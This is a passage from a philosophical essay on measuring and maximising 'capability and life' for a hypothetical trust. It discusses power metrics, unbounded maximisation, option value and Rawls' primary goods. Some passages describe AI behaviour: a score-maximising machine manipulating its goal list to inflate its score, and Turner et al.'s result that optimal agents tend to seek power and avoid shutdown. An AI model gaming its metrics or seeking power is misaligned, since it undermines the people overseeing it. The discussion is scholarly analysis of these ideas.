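- *Delay invariance* requires the order of two situations to stay the same when every chance shrinks by the same factor. The only suitable functions are then powers, f(x) = αx^ζ, and the upward curve requires ζ to be above 1.
- *Composition additivity* applies to two situations that don't interact, when each goal is a pair with one goal from each. The power in the combined situation must be the sum of the two separate powers. The sums inside the formula multiply in this case, so F must be a logarithm.

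Someone who can be sure of reaching any one of *k* goals therefore has log₂ *k* bits of power. When everything is certain, this measure ranks situations exactly as counting does. Neutrality works much like Pattanaik and Xu's indifference between no-choice situations, and Sen's objection also applies to it, since the tenant with three flooded cellars and her neighbour with three dry flats both score about 1.6 bits.

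The exponent ζ adds a judgement about risk. Suppose one person is certain to reach a single goal, while another has an even chance of reaching whichever of three goals she pursues. If ζ is 2, the first has more power (0 bits against −0.42). If ζ is 1.2, the second has more (0.38 bits against 0). Heitzig and Potham recommend 2, partly for symmetry. If chance picks one of *k* goals regardless of what a person does, her score is (1 − ζ) log₂ *k*, and with ζ = 2 this is the negative of her score if she had full control. The symmetry is elegant, but it gives a person who likes long shots no reason to accept 2. Heitzig and Potham list ζ among their normative parameters, which seems right.

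Their measure does improve on counting by allowing for bounded rationality. They model a person who tends to choose what she wants but makes more mistakes as the number of options grows. Suppose a school-leaver's chance of picking the course she wants is e²/(e² + *k* − 1) when there are *k* courses. With ζ = 2, two courses give her about 0.63 bits of power and six give her 1.09, but twenty give her only 0.65, hardly more than two, because she would usually choose wrongly.

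This advantage, however, requires understanding the creature quite well. To calculate a score for an octopus's power, the trustees would need to predict what it would do if it wanted each thing on a list of possible goals.

### Adding up over many creatures

The founder was concerned with all living things, so her trustees need to combine scores. Heitzig and Potham combine the power of several people with the formula

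P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ·I), summed over all the people,

where a larger ξ gives more protection to those with least power. If ξ is 1, and one person with 1 bit loses it, no gain to one other person who started with 1 bit can make up for the loss. They intended this strong aversion to inequality, because their main worry was people losing power.

If the trustees apply the formula to the founder's clause, adding an otter can lower the total. With ξ = 1, a river with a single otter that has 2 bits of power has a total of 2. If a second, equally capable otter arrives, the total falls to 1. This happens because one of the axioms requires that adding an all-powerful person leave the total unchanged, so adding anybody less powerful must reduce it. Heitzig and Potham designed the formula for an existing population, and they expected problems of population ethics when people apply it on a very large scale.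 Trustees who relied on this total would have a reason to keep otters out of the river, even though the founder wanted both more capability and more life.

A rule for comparing distributions of options may still require counting the options. Barberà and colleagues report a result by Efe Ok, who set out plausible conditions under which transferring options from someone who has more to someone who has fewer makes a distribution more equal. He proved that only a ranking by number of options satisfies them. The trustees could avoid counting by weakening a condition, but they would then have to choose which one.

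### Lamps and doors

Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, proved how the two measures are related. They placed a third quantity between them. *Goal revelation* is how much an observer would learn, by watching what happens, about which goal an agent was pursuing. Their main theorem is a chain of inequalities:

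B ≤ I(G; ξ) ≤ I(A → ξ) ≤ 𝔈

In this chain, G is the goal, A is the agent's series of actions, and ξ now stands for the resulting series of states. Empowerment, on the right, is the most information that any behaviour could carry into the world. The next term, I(A → ξ), is the information that the agent's actual behaviour carries, so it can't be larger than empowerment. Goal revelation, I(G; ξ), can't be larger than I(A → ξ), because the goal affects the world only through the agent's actions.

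B is a minimum that follows from goal-attainment power. If an agent usually gets what it wants, and no series of events satisfies two goals at once, an observer can guess the goal from the outcome. For *N* equally likely goals, the share of wrong guesses is at most e = 1 − 2^I/*N*. A standard result called Fano's inequality then gives

B = log₂ *N* − h(e) − e log₂(*N* − 1),

where h(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e). If e is more than (*N* − 1)/*N*, which is no better than random guessing, B is zero. With two goals and a 90% chance of reaching either, B is about 0.53 bits.

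So a high chance of reaching one's goals guarantees some revelation and some empowerment, but neither of these guarantees a high chance of reaching one's goals. Suppose someone rewires the controls in the two-goal case so that pursuing either goal produces the other. An observer who knows about the rewiring still learns 0.9 bits, but the agent now never reaches the goal it pursues.

To show how empowerment fails, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues used a board of switches, which the trustees can imagine as an octopus in a tank. Four doors lead to food, a den, a mate and the open sea, which are the octopus's four possible goals. The tank also has five lamps. The keeper can connect the tank's controls to either the lamps or the doors, and the octopus has three steps in which to act.

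With the lamps connected, at each step it can switch any one of the five or wait. Six options at each of three steps give 6³ = 216 distinguishable histories, so its empowerment is log₂ 216, or about 7.8 bits. With the doors connected, it can go through one of four doors at the first, second or third step, or never go through any. That gives 4 × 3 + 1 = 13 histories, or about 3.7 bits.

| Controls connected to | Empowerment | Goals the octopus can reach | Goal-attainment power |
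|---|---|---|---|
| Lamps | 7.8 bits | none of 4 | no finite score, since the sum is 0 |
| Doors | 3.7 bits | all 4, for certain | 2 bits |

A keeper who maximised empowerment would connect the lamps, and the octopus would starve despite its great influence over the lighting. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues worked out the case with seven switches, which gives 9 bits against the same 3.7, and proved that the gap grows without limit as switches and steps increase. They counted whole histories, whereas Klyubin and his co-authors considered only the final state, but the lamps rank higher either way. Counting only final states, three steps can produce 26 patterns of lamps but only five positions for the octopus, or 4.7 bits against 2.3.

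The measures agree better in ordinary cases. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues generated 1,000 random environments with 50 starting states each, and made every outcome a possible goal, which ruled out cases like the useless lamps. Empowerment and goal revelation picked the same best state 57.8% of the time, and revelation and B did so 41.8% of the time. The paper compares this to a coin flip, though random picks from 50 states would agree only 2% of the time. The state with the highest B was on average at the 96th percentile for revelation. The measures are reasonable substitutes for one another when every outcome matters. They disagree badly when some outcomes don't matter, and many outcomes involving dust, lamps or weather don't matter to anybody.

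However, the lamps in this example are worthless only because the list of goals includes no pattern of lamps. If this octopus loved making patterns of light, the keeper who connected the lamps might have helped it. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues could construct the failure because they had stipulated what the agent might want, but the trustees don't know what an octopus wants.

### Dividing one goal into five

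Goal-attainment power avoids the mistake about the lamps by relying on a list of possible goals, so the score depends on how somebody divides up the list. When the octopus is sure it can go through any of the four doors, it has log₂ 4 = 2 bits. Suppose the sea outside has five coves, and the octopus could always be sure of reaching whichever one it chose. If a keeper replaces "the open sea" on the list with the five coves, there are eight goals and the score rises to log₂ 8 = 3 bits, even though nothing in the tank or the sea has changed.

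Dividing up the sea can reverse a comparison between tanks. A different tank with six goals that could be reached with certainty would score about 2.6 bits, which is more than the octopus's tank scored before the keeper divided up the sea and less than it scored afterwards. A keeper whose salary depended on the score would therefore have a reason to make such divisions. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues note that a machine built to maximise the score could likewise manipulate the choice of goals to raise it.

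Empowerment has a similar weakness. It counts distinguishable states, and somebody has to decide which differences make two states distinct. If the keeper's model records only whether the tank is lit, the 216 histories shrink to a handful. Recording the brightness of each lamp would increase the number. When the trustees' ontology changes, as it did over viruses, the measured capability of every creature may change too.

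Heitzig and Potham write that a list of goals can distort the score if some goals come in many more variations than others, or are much broader. In an appendix, they suggest making every possible state a goal, so that nobody has to write a separate list.

Applied to the tank, this measure again favours the lamps over the doors. With the lamps connected, the octopus can be sure of producing any of 26 patterns within three steps, and each pattern now counts as a goal. With the doors connected, it can be sure of reaching only five states, including the one it is already in. Ignoring the discount for delay, its power is 4.7 bits with the lamps and 2.3 with the doors, the same values that empowerment gave when it considered only final states. Heitzig and Potham intended the simple version for worlds in which each state can be reached by only one route. Where several routes lead to the same state,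 as with the lamps, they would count the continuations of a history instead, which also favours the lamps. Their measure was better than empowerment because it used a list of goals.

### Whether structure is enough

Their more general defence is that the information they use is "rather structural than semantic". A machine might reliably learn the states of the world, the actions available and the probabilities of moving from one state to another, whereas what people mean or value is much harder to learn. For the list of goals, they suggest drawing on what large language models have learnt about goals in general, which would require no data about any particular person.

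This is a good reason to expect fewer errors of one kind, because a machine that doesn't guess what a woman wants can't guess wrongly. Her power will also still count if she changes her mind. But the probabilities apply to states, and the structure doesn't determine how finely to divide those states. A map that shows the sea as one region and a map that divides it into five coves can both be accurate. Language models learn from what people have written, so they would probably supply goals that people have thought worth writing about. Heitzig and Potham also acknowledge that their model of human behaviour includes some elements that carry meaning, such as habits and social norms.

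The trustees could fix a description before they see any results and use it for every comparison. This would stop a keeper from dividing up the sea after a bad year, but the description wouldn't be neutral, because whoever chose it would have decided how much the sea counts relative to the den. A more cautious approach would be to try several reasonable descriptions and trust only the rankings that hold under all of them, though the trustees would have to judge which descriptions were reasonable.

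Some comparisons hold whatever the weights. If every goal on a list is at least as attainable as before and one is more attainable, goal-attainment power rises for every value of ζ. Adding an action that leaves the effects of the others unchanged never lowers empowerment. Adding an option never lowers a total of attribute weights if no weight is negative. A salmon that gains a fish ladder and loses nothing has gained capability by any of these measures, even if the founder knew nothing about salmon.

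The school report fails this test because the pupils gained bookkeeping but lost the fiddle. The fish ladder may fail it too once the trustees consider the whole river. Salmon that climb it will breed upstream, and their young will eat insect larvae, which will then be less likely to reach adulthood. The founder's clause covers insects as well as fish. Most of what her trustees could do will help some living things and harm others, and in those cases they can't say whether capability has increased until somebody decides how to weigh a mayfly's chances against a salmon's.

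## Whether a quantity without an upper limit can be maximised

Suppose somebody decides how to weigh mayflies against salmon, so that the trustees can give every possible future a single score for capability and life. The founder's clause then seems to require them to make that score as high as possible, but if the score has no upper limit, they may have no way to comply.

### The spending date

Say the trust has £1 million, which grows by 3% a year after inflation. The trustees may spend it only once, and a pound buys the same amount of capability in any year. After 100 years they would have about £19 million, and after 200 years about £369 million. Whichever year they choose, waiting one more year would have bought 3% more capability, so there is no best year. If they always wait, they never spend anything, which is worse than spending it all on the first day.

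In 1983, the philosopher John Pollock asked when to drink a bottle of EverBetter Wine, which keeps improving forever. Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* (2013) reprints the passage. Landesman's *When to Terminate a Charitable Trust?* (1995) presented the same problem as a dilemma for altruists who want to do the most good.

The founder couldn't name the best year even if she knew the return on every investment until the end of time, so her ignorance doesn't cause the problem. An open-ended goal can therefore fail to guide those pursuing it even when its setter fully understands it.

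*The Philanthropist's Paradox*, an online essay about the same puzzle, considers two ways out. The first is that the fund might grow large enough to solve all the world's problems, leaving no reason to wait. That doesn't help here, because no amount of life counts as enough under the deed. The second is that the universe might end. The best date would then be shortly before the end, which is a definite answer but one that few founders would like.

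In a universe without end, no year comes after all the others, so a donor could not save for an infinite number of years and then give away an infinite sum, as a reader of the essay suggested. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, show that picturing the end of an endless process can mislead. In their example, a bank gives a man ten numbered roubles at noon on condition that he burns the lowest-numbered one he holds. It repeats the offer at 12:30, at 12:45 and so on, infinitely many times before one o'clock. His pile grows by nine roubles each time, yet at one o'clock he has none, because he burned each one at some earlier moment.

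If the trust can fail, the answer depends on the risk of failure. Suppose that each year it has a 2% chance of losing everything, to war or fraud. The expected value of the fund, which is its size multiplied by the chance that it survives, then grows by a factor of 1.03 × 0.98 = 1.0094, or about 0.9% a year, so there is still no best date. With a 4% risk the factor is 1.03 × 0.96 = 0.9888, so the expected value shrinks by about 1.1% a year and the trustees should spend now. The dividing line is a risk of about 2.9%, and nobody can estimate this risk that precisely.

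### Choosing a date that is good enough

The founder could decide that £20 million is enough to spend and tell her trustees to stop at that amount, which would take 102 years to reach. This is *satisficing*, choosing an option because it is good enough even though another is better.

Tenenbaum explains in *Acting and satisficing* why this is harder to defend than it looks. Somebody selling a house may reasonably accept $150,000, although she would probably get more if she held out. But if a buyer offered her a choice of $150,000 or $160,000, it would be irrational to take the lower offer. Holding out is different because it takes time and disturbs her peace of mind. A maximiser can take those losses into account and say that the seller did the best she could overall.

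By assumption, the trust loses nothing by waiting, so someone can object that 23 more years would turn £20 million into £40 million. But a similar objection applies to every date, so it doesn't show that the founder should have chosen any particular later one. Arntzenius and colleagues suggest that in such cases we stop asking which choice is rational and only rank the choices. Year 125 is then better than year 102, which is better than year 50. Satisficing allows the founder to stop at some date in this ranking, but she still has to choose which one.

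### Endless payments

Trustees who could pay out part of the fund every year would avoid the worst result. If the trust lasts for ever, though, many policies pay out an infinite total, and the totals don't show which policy is better. Economists compare such policies with an *overtaking criterion*. Payments a₁, a₂, a₃, … are better than payments b₁, b₂, b₃, … if there is a year T such that

a₁ + … + aₙ > b₁ + … + bₙ for every n ≥ T.

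Suppose there is no risk of loss and the trustees pay out 2% of the fund at the start of each year. The first payment is £20,000, and later ones rise by about 0.9% a year. If they pay out 1% instead, the payments start at £10,000 and rise by about 2% a year. The 2% policy is ahead for more than a century, but by the 110th payment the 1% policy has paid out more in total and it stays ahead, so it is better by the overtaking criterion. By the same criterion, 0.5% is better than 1%, and 0.25% is better still, but 0% pays out nothing. The trustees can now compare any two of these policies, but there is still no best one.

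The criterion also can't rank two streams of payments if the lead passes back and forth between them for ever.

### Discounting

When planners deal with an infinite future, they usually keep the total finite by discounting, as *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) notes. They count a benefit for less the later it comes. If the fund grows at rate *g* and the trustees discount at a constant rate *d*, spending in year *n* has a present value of

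£1 million × ((1 + g)/(1 + d))ⁿ.

If *d* is larger than *g*, this value falls from the start, and the trustees should spend everything today. If *d* is smaller, it rises for ever and the puzzle returns. *When Time Isn't Money* makes the first point about an analysis of real foundations by McKinsey consultants, who assumed a discount rate of 15% and an investment return of 10%. At those rates, £1 million invested for ten years becomes £2.59 million but is worth only about £641,000 today. A foundation could at best break even, by giving away all its money immediately and spending nothing on administration.

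Some reasons for discounting are facts about the world, such as the yearly risk of losing the money. A commenter replying to *The Philanthropist's Paradox* raised another, that a pound may do less good as the world gets richer. But the founder can't discount life merely because it comes later, since she wanted more life in 2400 as much as she wanted more now. Discounting at 4% a year would make one creature today count for as much as six million creatures 400 years from now.

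The founder could instead set a horizon and ignore whatever happens after it. *Sequential Extensions* warns that a horizon which moves forward with the planner leads to inconsistent plans. Trustees who always look 50 years ahead will plan to spend in year 50, and a year later they will plan to spend in year 51. A fixed horizon avoids this, but then the date of spending depends only on which horizon the founder picked. If nothing after year 300 counts, the trustees should spend in year 300.

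### Binding the trustees

Because each board appoints its successors, the decision to wait comes up again every year. Arntzenius and colleagues describe a man in Purgatory to whom God offers two days in Heaven in return for one day in Hell. Every evening, before his days in Heaven begin, God makes the same offer. The man accepts each time and spends eternity in Hell. They think his mistake was to judge each offer without considering which later offers he would accept.

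The trustees could try to avoid this mistake by predicting what later boards would do. A board should wait if some later board would spend the money, and spend it now if none would. Suppose every board follows this rule and predicts its successors correctly. If some board spends the money, no later board does. But then the next board also has no later board that spends, so it should spend, which contradicts the prediction. If no board ever spends, then every board should have spent, which is also a contradiction. So the boards can't all follow the rule and all predict correctly.

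The founder can prevent this by fixing a year in the deed. Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that rational agents should welcome the power to bind themselves, and that agents who lack it may come to ruin without being irrational. In their main example, Eve may eat any finite number of pieces of an infinitely divided apple, but God will expel her from the Garden if she takes infinitely many. If she can bind herself to stop at a million pieces, she stays. This prevents her expulsion but does not identify a best plan, because a million and one pieces would have been better.

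Some real founders set an end date, although an older Aspen Institute study found that only 8 to 10 percent of foundations decide to close. Donors can also regret fixing a date. *The Philanthropist's Paradox* describes a hypothetical donor who cares only about people alive when he makes his decision. In 2017 he binds himself to spend his money in 2067, when it will have doubled and half of those people will still be alive. By 2067 he cares about new people as well, and he wishes he could invest for longer. The founder's trustees would have the same wish in the final year even if they still cared about the same people, because one more year would still add 3%.

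### Gambles better than any prize

After 500 years, the trust with a 2% yearly risk would be worth about £2.6 trillion, but its chance of surviving that long is only about one in 24,000. The expected value is still £108 million, far more than the £1 million the trustees could spend today. If they wait for the higher expected value, they will almost certainly achieve nothing.

The usual theory of rational choice tells people to maximise expected utility, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists infinite or unbounded value among four major challenges to it. The classic example is the St Petersburg gamble. Someone tosses a coin until it lands tails, and if this first happens on toss *n*, the prize is 2ⁿ units of value. The chance of winning 2ⁿ units is 1/2ⁿ, so each possible prize adds 1 to the expected value, and the sum is infinite:

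½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …

*A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2020) shows what is wrong with this without relying on an infinite sum. If the prize is capped at 2ⁿ units, the gamble's expected value is *n* + 1, so it is better than *n* units for certain. The uncapped gamble is at least as good as the capped one. Since this holds for every *n*, the uncapped gamble is better than every prize it can pay. If the trustees played and won 1,024 units, they would have a reason to give up their winnings for another turn, as they would after any other result.

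Simply adding an infinite value to the scale doesn't help. *Surreal Decisions* (2021) notes that this breaks one of the standard axioms of decision theory. Half of infinity is still infinity, so the trustees couldn't prefer certain endless life to a coin toss for it.

Beckstead and Thomas also prove that every theory of the value of uncertain prospects has at least one of three unattractive features:

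- *Recklessness*: for any finite gain that is certain, and any probability, however tiny, some larger finite gain with that probability is better.
- *Timidity*: there is some gain, with some probability, that no finite gain could improve on if its probability were even slightly smaller.
- *Non-transitivity*: A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

Suppose you are dying and have a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for ten years with a probability of 0.999, then for 100 years with a probability of 0.999², and so on. Each swap multiplies the prize by ten and lowers its probability by only 0.1%. After 50,000 swaps you have a ticket for 10^50,000 years and less than one chance in 10²¹ of receiving them. If at some point you would refuse such a swap however large the prize, you are timid. If you think every swap is an improvement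 and that improvements add up, you are reckless. The only other possibility is to deny that improvements add up, which means giving up transitivity. But trustees who did that might have no best option even among three, and so could not maximise at all.

Ignoring very small probabilities seems natural, but the results depend on how finely the outcomes are described. A guaranteed year of happy life can be described as a trillion slightly different outcomes, each with a probability tiny enough to ignore. Beckstead and Thomas construct a better version that ignores only the extreme ends of the range of outcomes, but under it, improving 10⁸⁰ lives with a probability just below the cut-off is no better than improving one life with a probability just above it.

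### The case for a bound, and its cost

Reckless theories have worse problems than recommending odd bets. Beckstead and Thomas argue that a reckless agent must prefer any chance of an infinite gain to any certain finite gain. Such an agent would give the whole fund to a stranger who promised endless life in return, even if the promise was only slightly credible. They add that the practical effect is unclear, because ordinary options might all have the same chance of leading to an infinite gain.

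The trustees can avoid both this and the St Petersburg gamble if utility has an upper bound. The amount of life can still grow without limit, and more can always be better, provided that each addition eventually matters less. For example, suppose that spending *x* million pounds has a utility of *x*/(*x* + 10), which approaches 1 but never reaches it. Without risk there is still no best year, but spending in year 200 gives 97% of that limit, so waiting a long time is sensible. With a 2% yearly risk, the best year is year 52, when the fund would be worth about £4.7 million.

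The drawback of an upper bound is that good things elsewhere make good things here matter less. If distant galaxies are full of flourishing creatures, the total may already be so close to the bound that restoring a marsh on Earth would have almost no value. Beckstead and Thomas find this implausible, since the trustees can't affect those galaxies. A bound can also make people extremely cautious. Suppose 10¹⁰ years of happy life would bring you very close to the bound. You would then prefer a coin toss that gives you either 10¹⁰ happy years or one hour of misery to one that gives you either 10⁸⁰ happy years or two hours of misery.

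Arntzenius and colleagues are reluctant to require utility to be bounded. In their example, Methuselah would prefer any chance of extra years of life, however small, to a guaranteed dollar, as long as the number of years was large enough. His preferences seem coherent, and only an unbounded utility function can represent them.

Still, a bound seems the safer choice for a trust, because trustees who maximised an unbounded expected value would keep the money until they had almost certainly lost it. But the founder didn't put a bound in her deed. The 10 in the formula largely determines the best date, and the goal of "more life" gives no reason to choose 10 over 100.

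### Doing enough over time

Tenenbaum thinks decision theory goes wrong earlier, by assuming that people have exact preferences to maximise. He thinks most ends are vague, and that we pursue them through many small actions. His example is Mary, who wants to run a marathon and also enjoys singing. At any moment, one more second of singing makes no difference to her training. But if she always sings for one more second, she never trains. She regards that outcome as unacceptable, even though she didn't clearly make a mistake at any particular second.

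Tenenbaum therefore judges her in two ways. At any moment, she may do what she most prefers, but she is also permitted to go for a run when she would rather sing. Over the whole period, she must use this permission often enough. She succeeds if she does enough running and enough singing, and "enough" has no precise threshold. There is no greatest amount of singing that still leaves time to train, so on his view even a perfect reasoner would have to satisfice.

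This conflicts with Arntzenius and colleagues, who hold that if each choice is rational, nobody can fault the sequence. They argue that people face only individual decisions, and that a rule about the whole pattern couldn't motivate any of them. Tenenbaum can fairly reply that Mary is free to run at any moment without being irrational, but on his account she is never required to run at any particular moment.

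Warren Quinn's self-torturer is a harder test. A man wears a device that gives him an electric current, with settings from 0 to 1,000. Each week he may turn it up by one and receive $10,000, but he can never turn it down. He can't feel the difference between one setting and the next. At 1,000 he is in agony and would give back all the money to return to 0. A maximiser with these preferences can find no best setting, because he prefers each setting to the one before but also prefers 0 to 1,000. On Tenenbaum's approach, the man should stop at some setting that leaves him richer and in tolerable pain, but it need not be any exact setting.

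A maximiser may answer that each step adds a little pain, too little to notice, and that measuring the pain would reveal a best setting. This is plausible for the self-torturer, who can compare settings 0 and 400 and see that the small steps add up. The answer doesn't help with the trust, where spending in a later year is always better and nobody has overlooked a drawback. Tenenbaum's approach rules out never spending, but it leaves the trustees free to choose almost any date to spend.

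His approach can be compatible with the founder's view that no amount of life is enough, because a person can do enough work towards an end that nobody will ever complete. Tenenbaum says that singing has no natural stopping point, yet a singer who stops hasn't failed. A trustee could likewise retire having done enough for the founder's purpose. How much is enough depends partly on her other ends, such as saving for her successors.

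### Maximising and continuing to increase

Maximising a quantity means choosing an option that no other option beats. This makes sense only if the trustees can rank their options without cycles and at least one option is at the top. If the list of options is finite, a ranking without cycles always has a top option. There can also be one if the trust has a final date, or if utility is bounded and there is a steady risk of loss.

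Even these conditions are hard to meet outside simple examples. In *Against Optimality*, Pollock considers a robot that has to deliver a document to either of two offices. Delivering it to the first is slightly better. Delivering it to the second and then recharging the battery is better still, but delivering it to the first and then recharging is better than both. Since almost any plan is worse than some other plan with more steps, he concludes that "the optimal plan" isn't well defined for an agent in the real world. One could compare only complete plans for the whole future, but no board could write one, and if the future is endless there may be no best one.

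A goal of continually increasing a quantity is less demanding than a goal of maximising it. The trustees need only compare each state of affairs with the one before, and a further increase must remain possible. Dewey's demand for more growth is a goal of this kind. If there is no risk of loss, a trust that pays out 1% of its fund each year can keep increasing its payments forever, although a trust that paid out 0.5% would eventually make larger payments.

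The instruction to keep increasing the total may be too weak. Trustees who add half a unit of capability, then a quarter, then an eighth, and so on, always increase the total but never add a whole unit. The instruction can also be too strict, because restoring a marsh may mean digging up a meadow first, which lowers the total for a year or two. No one can guarantee success either. A trust with a 2% risk of losing everything each year is more likely than not to do so within 35 years, and is certain to do so eventually if the risk never falls.

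The founder could deal with the first two problems by naming a pace and a period, such as an increase of a tenth every generation. Her trustees could try to meet this target without knowing the best possible future, or whether one exists. But she would have to choose the figure of a tenth herself, because an increase of a hundredth would also count as "more".

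## Capability as a means when the ends are unknown

Before the founder chooses a pace for the growth of capability, she needs a reason to want capability to grow at all. One argument draws that reason from her own ignorance:

1. We do not know what is worth pursuing for its own sake.
2. Capability helps with nearly any end.
3. So we should expand capability.

This argument suits someone who distrusts her own understanding. If the founder named an end, it might be the wrong one, but a trust that builds capability could pursue whichever end proves right. Similarly, a diplomat who doesn't know where she will live next year can sensibly renew her passport and save some money.

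But the diplomat is only partly ignorant, since she knows she will live somewhere that uses passports and money. A founder who had no idea what was worth pursuing couldn't rule out that the best life is one of renunciation, or that people should leave other living things alone. More capability might not help with those ends, or might even hinder them. The less she knows about ends, the less she can say about what helps achieve them, so the first premise tends to undermine the second.

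### An option for each future taste

Economists have worked out precisely when it pays to keep options open. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied a person who chooses an option set now and will choose a single option from it later, as someone books a restaurant before deciding what to eat. He started from a complete and transitive ranking of finite option sets, and imposed two conditions:

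- A set is at least as good as every set it contains.
- If adding the options in B to A brings no improvement, adding them to a larger set that includes A brings none either. In symbols, if A ~ A ∪ B, then A ∪ C ~ A ∪ B ∪ C for every C.

Kreps proved that a ranking meets both conditions exactly when it is possible to write the value of a set as

V(A) = Σₛ max U(x, s), taking the best option x in A for each s.

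Here *s* is one of the person's possible future tastes, and U(x, s) is the value of option x under taste s, multiplied by the probability of that taste. The person behaves as if she will learn her taste before the later choice and then pick the option that suits it best.

Suppose the founder thinks she is equally likely to end up caring about wild things or about learning. Option *a*, a marsh, is worth 10 to her if she cares about wild things and 0 if she cares about learning. Option *b*, a school, is worth 0 if she cares about wild things and 10 if she cares about learning. Option *c*, a footpath, is worth 3 either way.

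| Option set | If she cares about wild things | If she cares about learning | Value now |
|---|---|---|---|
| {a} | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| {a, c} | 10 | 3 | 6.5 |
| {a, b} | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| {a, b, c} | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Adding the school to the marsh doubles the value of the set. Then adding the footpath contributes no value, because she would never choose it, even though it increases the number of options. But the footpath is worth 1.5 if the marsh is the only alternative.

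The example supports a modest version of the argument from ignorance. A founder who doesn't know which of two things she will care about has good reason to keep the means to both. But she can identify those means only because she has a list of tastes and knows how well each option serves them. If the list were different, the footpath could be the most valuable thing on the estate.

### Where the list of tastes comes from

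An economist could try to infer the founder's list from how she ranks option sets, but many different lists can produce the same ranking. Sadowski (2009), in *Conditional Preference for Flexibility*, notes that representations of this kind can't separate a person's tastes from her beliefs about how likely they are. For example, the marsh contributes 5 to the total whether she sees a one-in-two chance that it will be worth 10 or a one-in-four chance that it will be worth 20. He proposes observing how her choice of option sets changes as she receives information.

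Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001), in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, widened the range of things to choose from and showed that essentially only one list of tastes then fits a person's ranking. They also allowed a person to prefer a smaller set of options, which Kreps's first condition forbids. A man who has given up drinking may prefer a restaurant that serves no wine. A founder who expects some future board to sell the marsh under pressure may prefer a deed that forbids the sale, even though it leaves her trustees fewer options.

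A list can also omit a taste that someone later turns out to have. Ahn and Sarver combined choices between option sets with later choices from those sets to identify when a person has completely overlooked such a taste. If the founder thinks the footpath adds nothing to a set containing the marsh and the school, but her successors sometimes choose it over both, her list omitted a taste that they have.

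Nehring (1999) suggests that people may value flexibility because they expect contingencies they can't foresee. This gives the founder a reason to keep the footpath even though she wouldn't favour it under any taste on her list. But she can't use the formula to work out how much to spend on keeping it. The formula's tastes also rank only options already under discussion, so an option nobody has conceived has no value under any of them.

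### Goods for any plan of life

In political philosophy, the best-known version of the claim that some means serve nearly any end comes from John Rawls. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he imagined people choosing the principles of their society without knowing their own talents, social position or aims in life. They still need some way to tell which principles would benefit them, so Rawls gave them an interest in *primary goods*, which include rights, liberties, opportunities, income and wealth, and the social bases of self-respect. He presumed that a rational person wants these things whatever else she wants, and prefers more of them to less.

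Thomas Nagel objected that primary goods are less neutral than they look, because they favour individualistic aims over conceptions of a good life that depend on how people live together. Money and free time help a man who wants to write novels. But someone who wants to live in a village where everyone shares the work and the worship needs other people to want the same, and giving each of them more money may make that less likely.

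Adina Schwartz made a similar objection about wealth. If the people who choose the principles all prefer more wealth to less, their society will be built around that preference. One of them may then discover that she is a socialist who finds such a society unacceptable. Rawls could reply that nobody has to accept more wealth than she wants. That reply works for a hermit, who can give his share away, but the socialist would still have to live among people who organise their lives around getting rich.

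Rawls later revised his account of primary goods in response to criticism, and the revised edition (1999) includes those changes. In "Social Unity and Primary Goods", an essay in Sen and Williams's *Utilitarianism and beyond*, he described primary goods as what citizens need to act justly and to form, revise and pursue a conception of the good. This is easier to defend than a claim about every possible end, but it relies on an ideal of citizenship, so it no longer justifies the list by our ignorance of people's ends. The founder could similarly aim at the capabilities that creatures need to revise their own ends, but this would leave out salmon and oaks, which presumably never revise theirs.

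### What most goals favour

Research on artificial agents has produced a mathematical version of the same claim. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, considered an agent that moves among a finite number of states. A reward function R gives each state a number, and the agent collects rewards over time, with later ones discounted by a factor γ between 0 and 1. They defined the agent's power in state *s* as

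POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

V* is the most reward a perfect agent could collect starting from *s*, and E is the average over some distribution of reward functions. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the state the agent is already in, and the fraction in front stops the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, independent of the others. An agent stuck in one state forever has a power of ½. If it can move at once to any of *k* states and stay there, its power is *k*/(*k* + 1), the average value of the largest of *k* such numbers. With two states its power is 2/3, and with nine it is 0.9.

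This is Kreps's idea with goals in place of tastes, since the value of a position is the average, over possible goals, of the best the agent could do from there. That value therefore depends just as heavily on which goals are on the list. Turner and colleagues point out that if the only possible goal is to be shut down, the agent has the most power when it has been shut down.

To avoid relying on one distribution, they asked what happens when the same rewards are assigned to different states. Suppose the trustees can give the whole fund to a lighthouse museum now, or wait a year and choose between the marsh and the school. Only the final use of the money matters, and a goal gives the three uses scores of 3, 2 and 1 in some order. The museum gets the 3 in two of the six possible orders, and the marsh or the school gets it in the other four, so waiting is best in most of them.

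Turner and colleagues proved general results of this kind. Suppose the long-run outcomes available after one action include a relabelled copy of those available after another. Under conditions that keep these outcomes separate from the rest, at least as many rearrangements of the rewards favour the first action as favour the second. In Pac-Man, for example, a player who runs into a ghost reaches a single "game over" state, while one who stays alive can still reach thousands of other outcomes. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, even though most of them look nothing like the game's own scoring.

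The theorems apply to perfect agents in finite environments, and they don't show that seeking power is always the best policy for most goals. Turner and colleagues describe an environment where it isn't, because they measure power as an average across goals, and a few goals that gain a great deal can raise that average. They also acknowledge that "most" counts every rearrangement of a reward function equally, although some may be much more likely than others.

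The three pairs of values in the founder's example, (10, 0), (0, 10) and (3, 3), can be assigned to the marsh, the school and the footpath in six orders. In four of them, the footpath gets a pair containing a 10, so giving it up lowers the value of the set from 10 to 6.5. In the other two, the footpath gets (3, 3), and giving it up leaves the value at 10. Most orders therefore favour keeping the footpath, but the founder's actual tastes give her no reason to keep it.

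### Useful to have and worth pursuing

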